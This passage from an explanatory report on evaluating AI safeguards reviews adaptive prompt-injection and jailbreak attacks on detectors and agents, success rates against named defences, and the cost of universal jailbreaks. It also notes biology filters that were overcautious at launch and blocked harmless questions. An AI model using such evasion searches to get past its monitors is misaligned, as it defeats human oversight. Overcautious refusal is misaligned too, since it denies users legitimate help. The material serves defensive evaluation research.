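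The biology filters were stricter still and at first blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related triggers by about 85%. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether triggers fell from 20% to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%. It is also unclear which triggers fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related triggers, including justified ones, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

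For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the old filter correctly blocked are now allowed, so interventions would have fallen even if the detector were no more accurate. To isolate any change in accuracy, a tester would have to run the old and new filters on the same prompts, labelled under a single set of rules.

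## Testing against attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector with a sensible threshold and good recall on unfamiliar datasets may still have been tested only on attacks chosen in advance. An adaptive test replaces the fixed list of prompts with an attacker, either a program or a person, that tries an attack, observes how the system responds, and revises the attack before trying again.

### How an adaptive test works

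Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by sending them to the defended system, selects the most promising and revises them into new candidates. The loop ends when a candidate achieves the attacker's goal or the attacker runs out of attempts.

The scoring step needs the most care, because the search will drift towards whatever earns a good score. An attack has to get past the detector and also make the main model comply, and these aims can conflict. If the score rewards only the first, the search may settle on text so garbled or so mild that the model does nothing harmful with it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combined the two aims in a single quantity that the search tries to make small:

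$$L = \alpha A + (1-\alpha) D$$

Here $A$ is small when the model is likely to start the harmful action, $D$ is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

Early in a search, when every attempt fails, a yes-or-no result doesn't show which attempts are better than others. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search program the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker who sees only successes can still get a graded score in some cases. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that agents working for many users may read the same planted text, so the attacker can use the number of agents that obeyed it as a score.

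Nasr and colleagues sort attacks into four families by where the new candidates come from.

| Family | Source of new candidates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculations on the networks' weights, which estimate how each change would affect the score | Weights of the detector and the main model |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model, which the tester keeps training to favour whatever scored well | Many attempts, with a score for each |
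| Search | A language model or a program that varies the best candidates so far | Many attempts, with at least news of each success |
| Human | People's own ideas | Whatever a user can see |

Gradient methods work very well on images, where a program can change each pixel slightly. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and Nasr and colleagues found these methods unreliable enough on text that they generally recommend the other three. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also fail, because an attacker model that fails on every attempt has nothing to learn from. It gets round this by training the attacker on increasingly robust targets. A run with no successes may therefore mean that the attacker was badly trained.

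As with a fixed set, the tester should repeat the test with the detector switched off and the same search budget, because a better attack usually works better on the main model too. The tester should also rerun successful prompts, since a search with hundreds of attempts may well find one that worked by luck and rarely works again. For tests on agents, the software in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) restores the agent's environment to the same state before every attempt, so that earlier attempts can't affect later ones.

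### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the best-known test of this kind in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the originally reported results. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search program attacked each of them in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

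| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Users' tasks completed | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded against three of the detectors in at least 90% of scenarios and against PIGuard in 71%. With 80 scenarios, the true figure for PIGuard could be from about 60% to 80%. PIGuard was also the strongest of the four against the fixed attack, but the fixed attack's 0% success rate against it gave no indication that an adaptive attacker would succeed in most scenarios.

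PIGuard resisted attacks, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether such resistance would remain if someone tuned the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded more often with this detector than without it, probably because of chance or because Nasr and colleagues had to leave out some scenarios for that detector.

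The other eight defences work differently. Most of them change the prompt or the main model itself.

| Defence | Method | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
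| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% with full knowledge |

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across defences, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did. StruQ's 100%, for example, means the attacker could always make the model produce a chosen phrase, which is easier than making an agent carry out a specific action. The four detectors faced the same attack in nearly the same scenarios, so their rates are more comparable, though each detector ran at its own operating point.

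The conclusion is also limited to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know whether a defence was running. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred participants succeeded, while the program had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the program did, so a company that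 hires one skilled tester should not expect the collective result.

Nasr and colleagues write that participants beat every challenge, although their tables list success rates of 0.0% for a few of them. Both can be true only if those rates are rounded down from very few successes among thousands of submissions. Rates per submission are misleading in another way. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so they probably reused prompts they already knew would work.

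### Other adaptive tests

Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection on 100 cases from InjecAgent, giving the attacker the weights of both the agent and the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. The agents ran on small models, and with no defence the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 9% on Llama 3 8B. Much of the increase on Llama must come from a stronger attack on the agent itself, so detection rates are better evidence of how well the detectors work. Protect AI's classifier flagged 61% of the original injections. After they adapted the injections to the classifier, it flagged 1% of those aimed at Vicuna and 10% at Llama. They did not measure how the defences affected harmless use.

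*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) covers agents that browse the web. The researchers built 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also reads a list of the page's buttons and links. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button leads to a harmful destination. In the adaptive version, a language model receives a description of the defence, then rewrites the pop-up and gets feedback from the defence for up to ten rounds. The researchers then try the best page three more times. An attack succeeds if the agent requests a malicious download, types into a fake login form or grants a permission before the defence steps in.

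| Defence | Page-reading agent, fixed pages | Page-reading agent, adapted pages | Screenshot agent, fixed pages | Screenshot agent, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (adds examples to the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
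| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The averages of about 92% cover 11 defences for one agent and 10 for the other. But the averages for the fixed pages, calculated here from the published results, were already around 80%. Most of these defences failed before any attacker had adapted, because the pages were new to them. WARD-2B, for instance, had stopped every pop-up attack in an older benchmark where the harmful purpose was explicit. SnapGuard gives the clearest evidence of adaptation. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which the fixed pages happened to trigger. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack on the undefended agents, so the smaller increases may only mean that the rewritten pop-ups were more persuasive.

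AutoDojo gives the attacker much less to work with. The attacker sees only whether its injections succeed, doesn't know which defence is running, and has six rounds to improve each injection. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard still rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive attack, compared with 52.4% for the adaptive attack with no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%. Results also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a filter has little to recognise.

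The average gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller than in the test by Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

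### Defences that held

Three of the ten defences in AutoDojo held up well: CaMeL, Progent and ROPE. None of them has to recognise an attack. They restrict what the agent may do, for example by refusing a payment if the recipient's name came from an untrusted document. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defence did. Progent and ROPE cost at most seven percentage points of completed tasks. (ROPE comes from some of the same researchers as AutoDojo.)

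*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check on the model's answers in ordinary application code, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Blocking secrets is easier than detecting jailbreaks because the developer knows in advance exactly what must not get out.

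Other results are mixed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for agents. Its developers reran their original attack loop against the finished guard, with the same budget they had used without it. The guard cut the attack success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest category. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and ran it against eight defences. None of them both resisted the attacker and remained useful on harmless inputs.

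A test shows only how well a defence holds against the attacks it includes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a guard model with a search that recombined a fixed pool of sentences. The guard cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. They then had a language model rewrite its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the budget, and 19% of the attacks succeeded. Testing with only the first attack would have missed one that succeeded about six times as often.

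The attacker's skill can matter as much as the method. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran teams of cooperating AI agents against Google's Gemini models with all outside filters switched off, so their results apply to models, not detectors. Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker Gemini attackers in practically every scenario. Against attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. An adaptive test from a year ago may therefore overstate how well the same defence would do today.

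### Signs of a weak adaptive test

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye published *Obfuscated Gradients*, which broke defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues recount that in 2020 Florian Tramèr and others broke 13 more defences, whose makers had already run adaptive tests. When a maker says it tested against adaptive attacks, readers therefore still need to know what the attacker did.

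The most common mistake is to run a well-known attack without adapting it to the detector. Zhan and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter caught 65% of the gibberish that a standard gradient attack produced, but about 1% when the attack also had to produce fluent text. The attack success rate on the Vicuna agent rose from 24% with the standard attack to 76% with the adapted one.

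Developers may also report an adaptive test without enough detail to judge it. JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for attacks adapted to their detector. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they didn't describe in detail what those attacks optimised, and no code was public. The paper reports that the standard attack did not get past JBShield, but an attack succeeded when it targeted the two internal scores the detector relies on.

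Some tests adapt the attack to only one part of a system. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that one of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none afterwards. In another test, his full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks adapted to just one of them. This is encouraging, but a real attacker would adapt to the whole set. With only 20 attacks, the true miss rate could also be as high as 14%, even if the attacks were independent.

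*GuardrailAgent* (2026) has a similar problem. Its developers replaced words with synonyms so that jailbreaks would no longer match a store of known prompts, which is one of the system's several checks. The overall detection rate went up, but an attacker who saw that would go back to the original prompts, so this test can't show that the system resists adaptation. If a revised attack does worse than the original in some scenario, the tester should count the original's result.

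An attacker can know a defence without adapting to it. In *MINE* (2026), the attacker fully knows the algorithm and its settings and uses that knowledge to design one attack by hand. That is a reasonable first attempt. If it fails, the attacker should see why and try again. A report of an adaptive test should include the number of times the attacker did this and the feedback the detector gave.

If the maker plots the success rate against the number of attempts, a budget that was too small is easy to spot because the curve is still rising at the end. Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but the attack on Gemini 4 Argon was still improving well beyond 150. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues say that their ten-round results are not upper limits. Extra attempts are also less useful if they all explore the same idea. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that leaving out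 a whole technique can overstate robustness, even if the attacker adapts well within the others.

Many tests don't include attacks by people. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they often know best where it is weak. A year later, Kurakin and colleagues wrote that human testing may be close to its limit on the newest models, because fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public contest work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks were a fixed set made for other models, so the low rate doesn't measure how well people would do if they could practise on the new models.

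The last fault is to judge a retrained detector by the attacks it was trained on. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the success rate of those fixed pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector's false positive rate on harmless pop-ups in the same style rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. They report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the zero applies only to the fixed pages it had trained on. After every retraining, the tester should restart the attack search from the beginning and remeasure the false positive rate.

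### Whether the attacker has to be realistic

Few real attackers see a detector's scores, get 800 attempts at each goal or can call on 500 people competing for prizes. A critic can fairly ask what a break under those conditions says about a filter in daily use. Ma and colleagues call the work by Nasr and colleagues a valuable worst-case test, but object that people often helped to generate the attacks, so others can't easily repeat the test or run it at scale. They prefer an attacker who plausibly exists, someone who can post a hotel review and pay for access to a good language model. (They also describe the attacker in that work as having the model's weights. That doesn't fit the detector tests, in which the attacker received scores and verdicts.)

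Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Encryption also relies on the attacker's limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than anyone has. They argue that a detector doesn't offer this kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day.

Strong access is also more common than the objection suggests. Anyone can download Prompt Guard or PIGuard and test attacks on it in private. Attackers can also practise on a different agent from the one they are targeting. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had successfully attacked a defended agent and tried them on agents built on two other models, with the same defences. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations. Unskilled attackers can also copy a reusable prompt once a skilled attacker has found one.

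The objection is right that a 90% success rate for the strongest attacker doesn't predict what share of next month's attacks will get through, and an operator may need that figure more. The test should use the strongest attack available if the detector's maker claims it is robust without naming any limits, if people can download it, or if a single successful attack could be disastrous. A weaker attacker is enough for a hosted detector that shows users only refusals, provided the claim states that limit. Even then, running the stronger attack once is worthwhile, because the difference between the two results shows how much protection the system would lose if the detector or its scores leaked.

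A fixed test is enough to check whether detectors cover known attacks consistently, which is all that Tehabsim and colleagues ask. They state that their attacker submits published jailbreaks and does not adapt. If a detector fails this test, there is no need to build an adaptive attack to confirm the failure. If it passes, an adaptive test is worth running, because the fixed test doesn't show whether the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts.

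### What a beatable detector is still worth

Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are limited but still useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. How useful a detector is depends on who is attacking and how much harm one successful attack does. Suppose 1,000 people attack a chatbot in a month, of whom 950 paste in prompts they found online and 50 adapt. A detector that stops 90% of the first group and 10% of the second stops 860 attackers and lets 140 through. For a shop that wants fewer embarrassing conversations, this is a large improvement. For a service that must not help anyone build a biological weapon, the 45 adaptive attackers who got through matter far more than the 860 attackers it stopped.

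A detector can also warn the operator before an attack succeeds, because an attacker who practises on the live system will usually set off many alarms first. The operator can use these alarms to suspend the account or study the method. The operator gets no warning if the attacker practises on a downloaded copy, and may get little warning of a prompt injection perfected elsewhere.

These benefits have to outweigh the burden on ordinary users, which was high for some of the detectors that resisted attacks best. Operators should also be careful about giving an agent more freedom because a detector is in place. If a company lets its agent send payments without confirmation because a filter scans incoming email, it is relying on the filter to stop the attackers who are most likely to get past it. Limits on what the agent may do, like those in CaMeL and Progent, still apply when the filter misses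 an attack.

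## Measuring the effort a break takes

Attackers who adapt get past most detectors eventually, so a buyer learns little from hearing that someone broke a filter. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every leading model they tried, but that some took far longer than others. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some breaks take almost no work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

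A result is more useful if it shows how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, how much money or skilled labor a break takes, and whether the same attack also works on other requests.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

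| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Testers often report no breaks at all. If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about 3/300, or 1%, by the same rule as for false alarms. At 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance. More generally, after $n$ failed attempts in the test, the chance for an attacker with $k$ attempts could be as high as

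$$1-0.05^{\,k/n}$$

If the tester makes only as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them fail, this upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is 95%, so the result rules out very little. Getting the limit below 5% takes about 58 failed test attempts for each attempt the attacker can make, or about 5,800 for an attacker who can make 100.

The formula also helps in reading public rankings. Gray Swan, which runs jailbreaking contests and sells guardrails, lists break rates per attempt in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 contest, the rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of a break after about 231 attempts on the first and 6 on the second. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so a single break that takes five messages has a rate of 20%. Its rates are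 therefore not comparable with those from a test that counts whole conversations.

### Why the formula fails for attackers who learn

An attacker who studies each refusal does not make independent attempts. The first 300 may all fail while the attacker works out what the filter reacts to, and attempt 301 may succeed, along with nearly every attempt after it. The 1% limit doesn't cover that case, because it assumes later attempts will be like earlier ones.

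Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon seem to show this effect. The attacks had broken 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts. At a constant rate they would have broken about 26% after 320, but they broke 34%. Unless chance explains the difference, the later attempts succeeded more often than the early ones.

The formula can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose 1% of harmful requests always get an answer and the other 99% never do. A random attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, but someone who needs the answer to one particular request still has only a 1% chance after 100 attempts. This may partly explain why most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts.

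The effort a break takes varies as much between attackers as between requests. Alongside its November contest, Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or about 1,260 attempts per person at a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 participants broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once if they had all made 1,260 attempts with the same independent chance of success. Many of the others probably gave up early, and the successful ones probably reused what worked.

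A tester can avoid this problem by treating each whole search as a single trial. Suppose an attack program starts from nothing 30 times, makes 500 attempts each time and never succeeds. The upper limit on its success rate is then about 10% per search of that length. The 15,000 attempts count as only 30 trials, but the limit accounts for whatever the program learns during a search, though not for the possibility of a better program.

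### Hours, money and reuse

Counting attempts works well for programs but less well for people, who may think for an hour between two prompts. For people, hours of work are a better measure, provided the total includes hours that didn't produce a break. Suppose five testers have 40 hours each. Two break the system and stop, one after 10 hours and the other after 30, while the other three use all their hours without succeeding. The successful testers average 20 hours, but the group works 160 hours for two breaks, or 80 hours per break.

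An hour count also needs a description of the attackers and the system they attacked. Ten novices working for an hour each are no substitute for one specialist working for ten hours. The title of the first paper on Anthropic's classifiers includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming" (attacking a system to test it), but the testers spent those hours on the prototype, which had an impractically high refusal rate.

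Testers can add up different kinds of effort, such as computing time and wages, by converting them to dollars. But the dollar cost of queries depends on the provider's prices. If a company halved its prices, the queries needed to break its model would cost half as much, even if its safeguards stayed the same. A tester who reports dollars should therefore also report the number of queries.

Whether an attack is reusable can matter more than the cost of the first success. An attacker who needs 50 answers and must run a new $20 search for each will spend $1,000. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who uses one pays for one search and then only for the queries. A filter that can't stop every one-off attack is still useful against anyone whose plan has many steps if it forces them to start again for each request.

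### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. From hundreds of millions of valid combinations, the software drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

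The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for technical details with hardly any legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

Running every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested in stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

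| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Skill made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert did not tune the combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

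Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. It requires that no readily discoverable combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. They chose this standard because other developers already use defences that meet it. Known engineering could therefore prevent the breaks that make a model fail, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

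This is partly because Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to its target. They considered such attacks too expensive to run at this scale, though they note that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. The results for the two strongest models therefore cover only a very large set of static attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that Claude Fable 5 also had a cyber jailbreak in June, which Anthropic had dealt with by the time it relaunched the model on 1 July. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks after the relaunch.

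FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. The July results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which both came out in November. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, attackers broke GPT-6.2 Astra on 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon on 5.7%. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures because they count single breaks, not reusable ones.

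### Where the dollar figures come from

The figures of $58 and $278 are the total spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also calculate a stricter figure, for an attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. With the symbols slightly simplified, the expected cost is

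$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[K_1 + s\,(K_2-K_1)\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

Here $c$ is the average price of a query. The attacker screens each combination with $K_1 = 8$ queries, and a share $s$ passes. Those that pass get further queries, up to a total of $K_2 = 103$, to confirm they are reliable. $N$ is the number of combinations in the pool, $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps, and $R$ is a correction for near-copies.

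For example, suppose a query costs 2 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, and one in 50 proves reliable. Each combination then takes 12.75 queries on average, or about 26 cents, so trying 50 costs about $13. If $R$ is 1.5, the cost rises to $19. The correction assumes that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. That is debatable, because an attacker who picks at random from a fixed pool will reach the first success equally soon in both cases.

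By this method, breaking Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581. The change of method alters the ranking of the domains but not of the models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but by the stricter method cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. A buyer who cares about one domain should therefore not rely on either figure alone.

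The announcement also states that spending $58 produced harmful information from Grok in every domain. The full paper lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

The estimate of more than $14,200 needs the most caution. When no combination works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore set $W$ to 3, the largest expected number of successes still compatible with finding none. The result is about a third of the cost of testing the whole pool. It would double if they tested twice as many combinations and again found no successes, so it mostly reflects how many combinations they tested.

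It is also a lower limit on the average cost, although they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the true average were $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed after spending $1,000 or less.

The figure may also be too high. The paper gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens combinations first and for one who runs the full 103 queries on each. Screening cut the typical cost for Grok from $925 to $164. It should save even more on a model that defeats nearly every combination, because each failure then takes 8 queries instead of 103. The published formula would put the limit for an attacker who screens near $1,100, unless the calculation includes a step that the paper doesn't describe. Claude and GPT would still lead, but by about ten- or twentyfold rather than "over a hundredfold".

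By contrast, the automatic judge's errors make the weaker models look harder to break than they are. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were evenly spread, a combination that worked on every request would score about 76% overall, just above the 75% threshold, but only about 67% in biology, where it would fall short. The misses can't be perfectly even, since ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

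These prices exclude wages and the cost of building the software, and Timm and colleagues warn that they are useful for comparing models but not as absolute figures. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### Whether the detector or the model did the work

The leaderboard measures whole systems, so its prices don't show how good the detectors are. A side test provides some indirect evidence. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's interface rejected them before the model produced anything. The table gives the average across their two sets of requests, with the stricter cost of a universal jailbreak in brackets.

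| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% (none found) | 99% (none found) | 90% (none found) |
| Chemical | 39% ($102) | 1% ($307) | 1% (none found) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% ($136) | 0% ($393) | 11% (none found) |
| Explosives | 0% ($164) | 0% ($316) | 8% (none found) |
| Cyber | 0% ($206) | 0% ($581) | 88% (none found) |

For Grok and Gemini, biology was the only domain where the interface rejected most plain requests and the only one where random search found nothing. This suggests that a filter in front of the model helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood random search in chemistry and explosives, where its interface rejected few plain requests. The model's training, or a check on its answers, must explain most of its resistance there.

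Testing with the filters switched off separates these contributions, as in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried requests about evading screening on several versions of the model. With all safeguards on, every version refused. With the separate biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so its perfect result had depended on them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, even with the classifiers off.

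Claude Fable 5's interface rejected every plain request in all five domains. But the leaderboard does not test harmless prompts, and Fable 5's biology filters were overcautious at launch. Any measure of the effort needed to break a system should therefore be reported with the system's false positive rate.

### GovAI's proposal for common reporting

Developers mostly describe their safeguards in their own terms, which makes the safeguards hard to compare. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its first recommendation is that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. Its second is that they report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass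 the safeguards, and how capable the model is once they have.

FAR.AI's leaderboard supplies part of the second item, though only for attacks that don't adapt. The capability of the bypassed model matters because a jailbreak that takes little effort can still be harmless if the model has little knowledge or the attack impairs its reasoning.

GovAI's third recommendation is for developers to report on each major form in which they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. The next two are to specify how safeguards will get stricter as models become more helpful to would-be attackers, and to report how developers reassess those safeguards after new findings. The last two would give vetted researchers freer access, with extra oversight to compensate.

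Guardrails should be retested even if the developer announces no new version. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a fixed set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results were stable over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. If a filter can loosen that much within days, the effort needed to break it may change too, so evaluators should report the date on which they measured a break rate.

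GovAI also sketches how to combine several results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a system is adequate against a given kind of attacker. A level is easier to use in a rule or a contract than a curve of attack success against effort. But two systems could reach the same level for different reasons, such as one resisting jailbreaks and the other banning suspicious accounts quickly. A buyer would therefore still need the separate results.

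### Bounties and contests

A bounty offers money to anyone who can break a system. If someone claims a $10,000 reward, at least one person was willing to do the work for that sum, so the reward is a rough upper limit on what a break costs a person with that skill, although some people also do it for the reputation. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because it may be that nobody could break the system, that few people tried, or that someone found a break but expected to earn more elsewhere. The sponsor should therefore publish the reward, the rules for winning it, the number of people who took part, and the hours or attempts they spent.

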